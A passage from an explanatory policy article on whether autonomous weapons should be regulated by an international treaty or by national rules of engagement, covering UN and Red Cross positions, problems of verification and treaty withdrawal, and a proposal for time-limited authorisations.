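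Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "not closed" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the others. Under that proposal, a munition that targets launchers might be legal, with limits, but one that targets soldiers would be prohibited.

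The Red Cross also pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. It was put to a vote in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but do not bind governments. The states that want a treaty could write one outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 after talks in Geneva had produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China did not join the mine ban. The United States still used hardly any such mines over the next two decades, so a treaty may influence governments that reject it. Russia, however, has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine.

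### Rules that can change overnight

Governments that oppose a treaty can make a reasonable case for leaving the limits to national rules of engagement (ROE). The law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, and ROE add limits that suit the place and the enemy. A rule that makes sense for a ship shooting down missiles may be far too loose for a munition over a town. Commanders can also tighten ROE within hours when something goes wrong, whereas a treaty may be out of date by the time diplomats finish negotiating it.

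A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not see a change in a munition's settings that removed the need for a person to approve each attack. A government that kept its word might be at a disadvantage against one that cheated.

Governments can change rules of engagement quickly, which makes the rules useful but also a weak guarantee. Israel's daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger lasted two days, and outsiders learned about it from journalists more than a year later. The Pentagon did not announce its approval of a targeting doctrine that anticipates fully autonomous systems. If a government changes its rules in secret, its legislature cannot object before weapons are used under the new rules.

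The people these weapons may strike are in an even weaker position. A government is responsible for its ROE, and a democratic government answers to its own voters, but the driver of the flour lorry probably had no vote in the country that launched the munition. A treaty would give his government some say in advance over what another country's machines may do to him.

A later government can leave a treaty, but it may have to wait. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all began to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. They had to announce their withdrawal, give their reasons and wait six months. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires a year's notice, and a party that is at war when the year ends stays bound until the fighting is over. A government could therefore still abandon a protocol on autonomous weapons under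 that convention, but not immediately after deciding to go to war.

Most objections to a treaty apply to detailed rules, such as how many minutes a munition may search or what confidence score its software must reach. Those rules belong in ROE. A treaty could set only a few outer limits that should not vary with the mission. For example, it could require every autonomous weapon to stop attacking after a fixed time unless a named commander renews its permission. Verification would still be difficult, but an army that followed such a rule would have a record of each renewal that it could show investigators after an attack.
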